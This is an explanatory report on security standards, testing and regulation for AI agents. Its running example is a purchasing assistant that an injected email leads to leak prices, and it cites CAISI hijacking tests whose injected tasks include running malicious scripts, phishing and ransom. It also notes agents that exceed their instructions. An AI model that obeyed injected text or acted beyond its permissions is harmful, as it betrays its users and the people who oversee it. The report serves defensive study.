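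The screen can show where a file came from only if software tracks the data through each step, as CaMeL does. That software can also block an action without asking anyone. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor this way with one agent, the share of runs with an unsafe result fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

People also approve harmful actions when there is no attacker. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. Some participants approved actions one at a time. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

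About 60% of the excessive actions went ahead under the standing rules, compared with about 40% when people approved each action separately. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. A company that wants fixed limits should therefore probably not leave its buyers to write them.

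Many users stop reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of coding agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

The furniture maker can apply these results to its own risk assessment, which estimated an 18% chance a year of leaking prices. If buyers caught 13.6% of the bad messages, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance would fall only to 16%. If they caught 76%, as participants did with the best screen in Hossain's study, it would fall to just under 5%. Buyers would have to catch about 95% to meet the company's limit of 1% a year. Neither study observed buyers checking their own company's messages, so the exact figures are unreliable, but approval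 alone seems very unlikely to be enough.

### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default sent risky actions to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that were also shown to the 1,053 testers. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the text of an injected email doesn't reach it directly, and neither do the agent's explanations for its actions. A similar classifier for the purchasing assistant would receive a question about deliveries, followed by a tool call to send a message full of prices to an unknown address.

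An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For instance, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) without mentioning that this might overwrite its history. A classifier therefore adds a layer that reduces risk but doesn't enforce a fixed boundary, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

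### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can also decide in advance which combinations of abilities an agent may have. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, extends Willison's trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
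- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. It needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The purchasing assistant has all three properties. The furniture maker could let it read mail only from trusted senders, take away its access to the price records, or let it send only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has checked. Each of these changes would meet Meta's rule. The rule also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The furniture maker's rule similarly blocks mail to unapproved addresses once the assistant has opened the price records.

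In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because, unlike his trifecta, it covers harmful changes as well as data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram labelling every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can make changes could do harm without access to private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes all sensitive systems, even those that hold no private data. An agent without that property can write and communicate, but only with systems that don't matter for its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

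The reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because the developer now has to decide which systems matter and can easily get that wrong. For example, a shared calendar may look unimportant, but an assistant with access to it could cancel a meeting with the company's largest customer.

The rule also depends on keeping sessions apart. Suppose the assistant reads a hostile email in one session and saves an instruction from it to memory, then opens the price records in the next. Each session may appear to have only two of the properties, but the attacker's text has reached the session that opens the price records. Developers should therefore treat memory and any file an earlier session wrote as untrustworthy input.

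Meta's description of the reduction in risk as deterministic is fair when software blocks an address. But a developer can also satisfy the rule by having a person approve each message, and the evidence that approval works is poor. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways a compliant design can fail.

Meta does not present the rule as a protection against agents' own mistakes. The agent that tried to delete the wrong job may well have followed the rule, since it might have read only its user's instructions. The furniture maker also needs the narrower permissions and spending limits to guard against accidents.

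### OWASP's two lists

OWASP published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Three of its entries bear most directly on tools and permissions:

| Entry | What goes wrong | Does it cover harm without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's goal or plan | No |
| ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe way | Yes, including after an ambiguous request |
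| ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | The agent gains or passes on access through inherited credentials or delegated trust | Yes, when it does so unintentionally |

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges among the causes of tool misuse, and Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* adds the agent's own incorrect reasoning. The competitor's email would count as goal hijack, and the unsafe calls that followed would count as tool misuse. If an assistant cancelled an order after misreading a buyer's question, that would be tool misuse alone. A company that addressed only goal hijack would therefore miss accidents like this one.

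To counter tool misuse, Akto recommends checking a call's arguments before the call runs and enforcing authorisation independently of the agent's reasoning. It also advises monitoring for sequences of calls that each look legitimate but together produce an unauthorised result, as happened in the theft of the price list.

OWASP's older list covers language-model applications in general, and OWASP gives 3 August as the date of the 2026 edition. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. A system has excessive agency when it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Every limit in this section therefore addresses excessive agency, whether or not an attacker is involved.

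For this edition, OWASP compared experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the list, says the two match most clearly on excessive agency. This comparison is a better basis for a ranking than opinion alone, although it leaves out incidents that companies never notice or report.

Neither list is a standard that a company can conform to, as EN 304 223 is. OWASP has also accepted a donated Agent Control Standard, which it expects to bring its guidance closer to being enforced while an agent runs.

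### What the Model Context Protocol controls

Under MCP, a server gives the agent's software the names and descriptions of its tools on request, and the software later sends calls to the server. Yan notes that no central authority verifies whether a description fully matches what the tool does, which is why Invariant Labs' tool for adding numbers could carry hidden instructions.

The 25 November 2025 edition of the MCP specification requires software to treat a tool's annotations, such as a read-only label, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Its authorisation rules, which build on OAuth, require a server to accept only tokens issued for that server and forbid it to pass tokens it receives on to another service. This prevents one form of the confused deputy problem, in which, for example, a currency converter uses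 the assistant's token to open the records system.

Those rules have two large gaps for the furniture maker. Authorisation is optional in the protocol, so a server can follow the specification and still accept calls from anyone who can reach it. And a valid token shows only that the assistant may call the mail tool, not whether this message should go to this address.

MCP also lets a server ask the user for information during a task. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI* notes that the specification warns against using this feature for sensitive material. Otherwise, a user might type a password into a conversation that the model can read and act on.

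A company can enforce its own rules by placing a proxy, an intermediary program, between the agent and its MCP servers. Yan built one that used a language model to classify each tool by its consequences. On 100 tools it had not seen, the classifier matched human reviewers on the main kind of action for 90%. However, it relied on the supplier's description of each tool, and Yan did not test it against descriptions written to mislead it. Someone at the furniture maker could classify an assistant's three tools by hand in a few minutes.

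### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) on its cybersecurity blog on 27 October, as the second post in a series on identity, authentication and authorisation for agents. As a blog post, it offers design advice and imposes no requirements.

The series accompanies a project that NIST opened for comment in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST asked, among other things, how a company might identify its agents, how agents differ from other software, and whether existing standards need to change for them. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that the project includes tracking the origin of prompts and data to inform decisions about an agent's actions. The project does not aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted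 sources. The furniture maker could use the results for its own assistant, but not yet for a supplier's agent that tries to log in.

The first post in the series drew on public comments on the paper and covered existing practices that are risky for agents. NIST says many of them have troubled identity management for decades. Captain Compliance lists shared credentials, tokens that never change, overly broad roles and too many approval requests. Fixing the first three would have prevented much of the damage in Bradshaw's hypothetical case, which involved no attacker.

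*Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026), from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers controls, a checklist of secure default settings, and a guide to classifying and handling data. The furniture maker needs to classify its data before it can enforce its rule on prices. Unless someone has marked which records contain prices, including the old quotations in the shared mailbox, its software can't tell when the assistant has opened one and block mail afterward.

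## What red-teaming is required, and when is it good evidence?

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The furniture maker needs it because a block on outgoing mail can look complete on paper and still miss an image link. Most standards require less than red-teaming. EN 304 223 requires testing before release but doesn't mention red-teaming, and ISO/IEC's red-teaming guidance is unfinished. AIUC-1, a private certification scheme for agents, goes further and has outsiders attack the agent every quarter.

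### Testing under EN 304 223

Principle 9 of ETSI's standard divides testing between developers and operators. Developers shall ensure that every model, application and system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. Operators shall then do their own testing before deployment, with the developers' support. The furniture maker therefore can't use the model developer's system card as a substitute for its own testing.

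The provision for operators refers only to "testing", so a company might check only that the assistant finds the right delivery dates. An assessor could answer that another provision requires the system to withstand adversarial attacks, which nobody can show without attacking it. That reading is sensible, but Principle 9 doesn't state it explicitly.

Independent testers are recommended but not required, so the furniture maker could ask the developer who wrote the system prompt to test the assistant. That developer knows the assistant well but will tend to try attacks they have already thought of.

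One recommendation, which comes close to describing prompt injection, advises developers to check that a model's outputs don't give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". This fits direct injection, in which the user is the attacker. But the competitor who emails the purchasing assistant is neither an operator nor an end-user, so a company could follow the recommendation without ever testing the attack that matters most to it.

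The standard has no pass mark. Operators choose controls in line with their own "corporate risk tolerance" and may take cost into account. The standard also sets no testing interval, so a company that keeps the same model and settings has no clear duty to repeat its tests, even if attackers have since found new methods.

ETSI planned a companion document, TS 104 216, to explain how to evaluate AI systems against the standard's provisions. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development. The document could give assessors a common method for Principle 9, but companies don't have to use it to conform, and it can't add to the standard's duties.

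Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, covers continuous conformity assessment. It explains how to turn high-level requirements into criteria that an organisation can check continuously, with automated reports. This approach would suit the furniture maker's block on outgoing mail, which a program could test every night. It suits red-teaming less well, because someone has to keep inventing new attacks.

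The Australian government's rules for its own agencies make a similar distinction. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, agencies must test response times and try incorrect or harmful inputs. Red-teaming, described as attempting to break a system's security and privacy measures, is recommended ("should") but not required.

### ISO/IEC's series on testing

ISO/IEC 42001 requires checks on an AI system but lets the organisation decide what they involve. The 42119 series is meant to help with that decision. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) applies an existing series on software testing to AI, with testers choosing their techniques according to the system's risks.

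ISO/IEC's planned standard on red-teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, has been a registered project since 15 April 2025. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists it as an approved work item, which is an early stage in ISO's process. The document would cover how to identify attack routes, plan and run an assessment, report the findings and fit red-teaming into a system's life cycle. It would apply to every type of AI system, but as guidance, so even the finished text wouldn't require anyone to red-team.

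ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* would contain requirements as well as guidance, and a working group has already drafted it. But it builds on the unfinished Part 7, and it concerns systems that take text prompts and return text, which describes a chatbot better than an agent. A tester who graded only the purchasing assistant's written answers would have given it full marks during the theft of the price list, because it was correct that three deliveries were due.

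### Quarterly attacks under AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the AIUC-1 certification scheme in 2025. According to Schellman, one of the scheme's auditors, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the auditor collects evidence about the applicant's controls. The tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and AIUC repeats them every quarter. Sensiba, another audit firm, says an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs before certification. BSI also audits operational controls for the scheme.

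As LatticeFlow AI describes it, one AIUC-1 control calls for qualified third parties to test resistance to adversarial inputs and prompt injection, using a recognised list of threats. ETSI only recommends independent testing.

A second set of controls concerns tools. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company would show how its software authorises each tool, limits the number or value of transactions and records the calls. Independent testers would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope. These checks cover accidents as well as attacks, since an agent can issue a wrong refund without any injected text.

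In AIUC's example, the report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the remaining risk. The institution that uses the agent, not the assessor, decides whether that risk is acceptable. So the pass criteria are specific to the deployment, and two certificates may be based on different criteria.

AIUC also recommends that financial institutions reassess a system after a material change, such as new models, prompts, tools, permissions or memory, or a change in the threat environment. The furniture maker could adopt the threat-environment trigger in its own procedures. It would then retest the assistant when a new attack was published, even if the assistant had not changed.

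A buyer should still ask whether the testers rewrote the scenarios after seeing how this agent responded. If they didn't, scenarios based on past incidents only test the agent against old attacks.

Independence is another concern. AIUC publishes the standard, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from the AI security company Mindgard. AIUC also attacks the agent in the technical tests and issues the certificate, although separate firms do the audits.

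| Document | Who tests | When | Against what | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Developers and operators, with independent testers recommended | Before release and deployment, and again for a new model | Unspecified | None, beyond the operator's own risk tolerance |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 (in development) | Not set in its scope | At points in the life cycle that it will recommend | Attack routes that the organisation identifies | None in its scope |
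| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with separate auditors for the controls | Before certification, then quarterly | Thousands of scenarios based on incidents | Criteria recorded for each deployment |

### How CAISI tested an agent for hijacking

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is one of the clearest public examples of how the choice of test changes the result. It describes tests of agents that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is now two years old, so the percentages are no guide to how current agents behave, but the comparison between ways of testing the same agent is still useful.

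CAISI used AgentDojo, the benchmark Google's researchers used to test CaMeL. It chose this model because the model was among the best on that benchmark at resisting injected instructions.

The staff first spent several days fixing bugs in the benchmark's scenarios and adding attacks with worse consequences. In one, the agent had command-line access to a simulated user's computer, and the injected text told it to download and run a program from an untrusted address. Others told it to send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or to send a personalised email with a dangerous link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently followed each of these three kinds of instruction.

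Then CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office and measured them on tasks they had held back. Testing on held-back tasks matters because an attack tuned to one request might fail on another. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack already in AgentDojo.

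Both figures are for the same model. The 11% is the success rate of the most effective old attack, not the average, so it was already the worst result for the model that the standard benchmark could produce. A tester who had run only that benchmark would have concluded that the agent resisted nearly nine attacks in ten.

The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, which simulate a bank, a travel service and a workplace chat. CAISI infers from this that a real attacker may not need to know much about the target's environment.

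In another analysis, CAISI looked at five injected tasks one by one:

- send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
- download and run a malicious script
- send a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient
- send a phishing email to each person the user is meeting that day
- email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals, and demand a ransom.

The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task. The malicious script attack often succeeded and could enable many further attacks. File theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it because it would do much more harm than one unwanted email.

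Finally, CAISI ran each of the five attacks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try with the same text.

### A test for the purchasing assistant

The furniture maker could plan its own test in a similar way, starting with a specific attacker's goal, such as getting the price list to an address outside the supplier register. A goal like "make the assistant misbehave" is too vague, because testers could count a rude answer as a success or dismiss a leak as a minor fault.

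The testers should attack the whole assistant, with its real prompts, tools, permissions and memory. AIUC likewise says that assessing the underlying model alone can't show whether a configured system is properly controlled. The test can use false prices and a copy of the mail server that catches outgoing messages. Someone also has to confirm that the copy is cut off from the internet, which nobody had done in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

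Running the attacks twice helps, once with the block on outgoing mail switched off and once with it on. The first run measures how often the model follows the injected instructions, and the second measures how much of the damage the block prevents. A company that does only the second run may find no leaks, even though a single configuration error could cause many.

Testers need time to study the defences and rewrite their attacks. Nasr and colleagues did this in *The Attacker Moves Second* and broke defences that had near-perfect scores. Like CAISI, the furniture maker should hold back some of the buyers' questions until the end. The test should also include ordinary tasks, because an assistant that refuses to open any email would resist every attack.

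A competitor who sends only one email can still get repeated attempts, because the message stays in the mailbox and the assistant may read it again each time a buyer asks about timber. If each reading had an independent 2% chance of triggering the theft, the chance of at least one theft in 25 readings would be about 40%.

The testers should judge whether an attack succeeded from records of what happened, not from the assistant's account. AIUC recommends keeping inputs, retrieved text, tool calls with their results, and approvals, and treating a model's written reasoning as an unverified explanation. The test report should count each consequence separately, because an overall attack success rate of 4% could mean that the assistant sometimes repeats a false delivery date or that it sometimes reveals the price list.

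### What can a clean result prove?

Suppose the testers make n attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is reasonably large, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

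With 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could therefore still be 1%. The table shows the chance of at least one success in a year, using the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, with each upper bound as p. Here k = 100 because the furniture maker's risk assessment assumed 100 hostile items a year.

| Attempts, none successful | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a leak per year at that rate |
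|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

These are the worst rates that the test can't rule out, and the real rate may be far lower. Even so, 300 failed attacks in a row would look like excellent evidence to an auditor, but that result is compatible with a leak in most years. To support its limit of 1% a year by testing alone, the company would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes. One success in 300 would raise the upper bound on the success rate per attempt from 1% to about 1.6%, which is a smaller change than people might expect.

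A program could make 30,000 attempts in a few days, but making them independent is harder. If 300 attempts are 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and all the versions of an idea tend to fail together, the company has learned little more than it would from ten attempts. When none of ten independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 26%.

Averages can also mislead. If each of CAISI's five attacks had had a 57% chance of success per attempt, and attempts had been independent, 25 attempts would almost always have produced at least one success. The actual figure was 80%. This could happen if, for example, four attacks each worked 71% of the time and the fifth never did, which would give an average of 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. The formula has to be applied to each attack separately, which is another reason to ask for each attack's results.

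An attacker who adapts breaks the assumption in a more dangerous way, because they learn from each failure. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure adds one percentage point to the next attempt's chance. After 20 attempts, the attacker has a 90% chance of having succeeded at least once, compared with 18% if the chance had stayed at 1%. The one-point gain is invented, but learning certainly improves the attacker's chances. CAISI's red-teamers raised their success rate from 11% to 81% by studying the model.

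The 3/n rule also covers only attempts like those in the test, however large the sample. A real attacker can search elsewhere for a text that works and send only that. The bound therefore applies to a real attacker only to the extent that the testers were as skilled, well informed and persistent. A report that gives the number of attempts but not who made them, how long they had and what they knew omits the information a reader most needs.

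### Should a standard set a number?

A standard could set a fixed limit, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. The main benefit would be that certificates become comparable. The furniture maker and its rival could no longer both pass with risk criteria that differ by a factor of twenty, and a customer could put the figure in a contract. A fixed limit would also make it harder for management to see the test results first and then decide that they are acceptable.

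Numerical limits do work in other safety standards. A standard for cycle helmets can limit the shock that reaches the head in a drop test, because any laboratory can repeat the same drop and the hazard doesn't change in response to the helmet's design.

CAISI's results are the best argument against setting a maximum attack success rate for prompt injection. With a limit of 15%, the same agent would have passed on the strongest old attack and failed badly on the new one. The result would depend at least as much on the attacks as on the product. If the standard fixed the attacks too, developers would train their models on them, and the scores would improve faster than security. CAISI's later *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* identifies the need for constantly evolving tests as a key challenge in measuring AI security.

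The acceptable attack success rate also depends on what the agent can do. A 1% rate might be tolerable for an assistant that can only misreport delivery dates but too high for one that pays invoices. AIUC makes a related argument to the Financial Stability Board about judging how material an AI system is. It wants common factors, such as the system's authority over transactions and whether its actions can be reversed, but no universal numerical thresholds. AIUC was not discussing attack success rates, but the same reasoning applies to them.

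Standards can still specify how much testing a company must do, even if they can't specify the result. A provision could require a minimum number of hours from independent testers who know the defences, a minimum number of attempts per consequence, and a report of every successful attempt alongside the upper bound. It could also require management to write down its own limit before the test begins. A customer could then compare the limits that the furniture maker and its rival had set.

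A standard could require a system to pass every test of the rules that software enforces, such as the furniture maker's block on outgoing mail. That requirement doesn't suit the model itself, because whether it fails a test depends on chance and the attacker's skill.

Comparisons between models are also useful without a threshold. CAISI notes that the sharp differences between models in the Gray Swan competition can help users choose. A standard could draw on a repeated contest like this, but a ranking would show the furniture maker only which model resists attacks best, not whether that model is good enough to trust with suppliers' bank details.

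## Which requirements are binding, which are voluntary and which are drafts?

Most of the documents that deal directly with agents are voluntary or unfinished. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding duty to protect an AI system against injected text. It will not apply until December 2027, and then only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which the furniture maker's purchasing assistant probably isn't. If the company operates in the EU, data protection law already requires it to secure the suppliers' contact details in the mailbox, whether an agent or a person reads them. That law doesn't cover commercial information in the mailbox, such as the price of oak.

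| Document | Force in December 2026 | Who it is for | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law that doesn't apply yet | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding law that applies in part | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
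| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Developers, operators and data custodians | Adopted December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Published December 2023 |
| UK Code of Practice | Voluntary | Organisations that build or run AI systems | Published January 2025 |
| US key practices for incidents | Voluntary | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Published October 2026 |
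| prEN 18282 | Draft standard | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| NIST overlays for agents | Planned | Organisations that use agents | Final versions planned for 2027 |
| NIST SP 2400-102 | Draft guidance | Anyone who designs, runs or governs AI systems | Comments until 18 December 2026 |

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Under paragraph 5, the system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The paragraph lists several attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but the competitor's email is clearly an outsider's attempt to alter what a system does. Paragraph 4 requires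 resilience to errors and faults, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems, so the article also covers some accidents.

A system can be high-risk because it has a listed use, such as decisions about employment, education or credit, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a toy or medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrows the second group. AI that only assists users or makes a service more efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

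Suppose the furniture maker also wants an agent to rank job applicants, which is a listed use. A hidden instruction in a CV could do harm here. Article 15 puts the duty on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. If the furniture maker buys a finished recruitment agent, it is only a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system.

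If the company instead uses a general office agent to rank applicants, it gives the agent a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider and must meet Article 15 itself. The amended Act requires the original supplier to help by describing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of service is enough to specify this, so the furniture maker should check the terms before repurposing an agent.

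The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives the late arrival of technical standards as the main reason. The start date for regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Article 113* of the amended Act contains the new dates.

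Systems already on the market get further relief. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design, in which case they all apply. This rule suits a medical scanner better than an agent. A provider might have to comply with Article 15 if it replaced the model in its recruitment agent with one that resists injection better, but not if it kept the weaker model.

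### How a standard earns a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard supplies a method of meeting Article 15 that authorities have agreed to accept, and it reaches that position in five steps.

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard. For the AI Act, these are CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering.
2. A joint committee writes a draft, and national standards bodies collect comments on it in a stage called the enquiry.
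3. The members hold a formal vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that the delayed AI standards could skip this vote after a positive enquiry.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

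Only the fifth step creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the standard may then presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Slides from the Council of the EU describe this presumption as a right, but an authority can still prove otherwise. Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then show in another way that their security is appropriate, which is harder when the law gives no figures.

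*prEN 18282*, the CEN and CENELEC standard meant for Article 15(5) of the AI Act, is still a draft, as the "pr" indicates. Its enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, and according to DIN (2026), the German part ran until 15 July. A catalogue entry gives its planned publication date as 12 January 2027 and its status under the AI Act as "Not Harmonized". The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité also lists it as under development.

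If CEN and CENELEC keep to that date, the Commission will have less than eleven months to review the standard before the duties begin. Skipping the vote would save time, but the committee would not address the enquiry comments until the next edition, so a weakness that reviewers noticed in 2026 could remain in the first edition.

The draft is more specific about injection than the standards already in force. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and its clause on testing has headings for the events that trigger a new test, the attacker's assumed knowledge, red-teaming and acceptance criteria. EN 304 223 leaves most of these to the company. The attacker's assumed knowledge could greatly affect test results, since CAISI's attacks succeeded far more often once its testers had studied the model.

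The draft gives generative models less space than older problems. For data poisoning and four other kinds of weakness, it sets out measures under separate headings, from prevention to limiting the damage. It covers threats to generative models, including language models, in a single subclause. A provider can replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences are changing so quickly, but it gives assessors a lot of room to disagree.

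The draft covers only attacks by malicious outsiders. If the recruitment agent deleted an application because it misread an instruction from the personnel manager, the provider would have to look to other standards, such as those the same committee is preparing on risk management and human oversight. Companies may also use the draft for systems that aren't high-risk, so the furniture maker could voluntarily test its purchasing assistant against it.

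ETSI's EN 304 223 appears not to be a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The "EN" in its name means only that it is a European standard. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the Act, and their committee is writing a separate one on cybersecurity. A provider could still use records from EN 304 223 as evidence for Article 15, but an authority wouldn't have to presume from them that the provider complies.

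An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act either. CEN and CENELEC wrote a different standard, EN 18286, for the Act's rules on quality management. Portail Qualité lists it as published in 2026, but publication is the fourth step, and EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only after its reference appears in the Official Journal.

### Where the Cyber Resilience Act reaches agents

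The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation on the security of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies place on the market. A coding agent that developers download can be such a product, even though it isn't high-risk under the AI Act. The purchasing assistant isn't one, because the furniture maker built it for its own staff and doesn't sell it. The regulation also generally doesn't cover an online service with no product attached.

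Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026, according to the law's final chapter, which Prighter's *Chapter 8* reproduces. It requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours, and severe incidents affecting a product's security. If criminals were using an injection flaw in a commercial coding agent today, the agent's manufacturer would probably have to report it. A flaw like EchoLeak, which researchers demonstrated but nobody is known to have used against customers, would not count as actively exploited.

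Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. One requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes this applicable. Read literally, this could keep every current agent off the market, because it is well known in the field that injected text can mislead a language model. However, the law defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions, so a manufacturer could argue that an injected instruction achieves nothing in its product because the software blocks the harmful action. That argument would be much more convincing for an agent with fixed limits on outgoing data than for one whose maker relies on the model's training.

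The Digital Omnibus added a paragraph to the AI Act under which a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The European Union's explanation limits this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. A company that sells a recruitment agent as software might therefore meet those requirements without using prEN 18282. Its product risk assessment would then determine how thoroughly it had to consider prompt injection.

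### The United Kingdom's voluntary code

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary. ETSI based EN 304 223 on it. A year later, techUK, a trade association, reported that the government would soon update the code to match the ETSI standard. It also reported that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was encouraging industry to adopt the standard. A British company choosing between the two should probably start with EN 304 223, which is also easier to cite in a contract with a customer elsewhere in Europe.

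EU rules may still affect British companies. The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if people in the EU use the systems' outputs. BSI remains a member of CEN, so if prEN 18282 becomes a European standard, it will also become a British Standard. But following it won't create a presumption of conformity with any British law.

### How NIST adapts its controls to AI

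NIST isn't a regulator, and its publications are voluntary for private companies unless something else obliges them to follow one. US federal agencies must use SP 800-53, its general catalogue of controls, for their own systems. Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security* notes that the catalogue also underpins security frameworks in the private sector.

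The controls are general. AC-6, for instance, requires least privilege for any kind of system, so an agency still has to work out what that means for an AI model. An overlay does part of this work for a particular use. In an annotated outline for the first overlay in the COSIS series, NIST (2026) describes the method roughly as follows:

1. Assume that the organisation already has the controls for a system of moderate impact, one whose failure could do serious harm.
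2. Take the attacks in NIST's catalogue of adversarial machine learning and match each with the controls that counter it.
3. Tailor each chosen control by filling in a value that the catalogue leaves open, changing the wording, or adding an explanation.
4. Let each organisation adjust the result to its own system.

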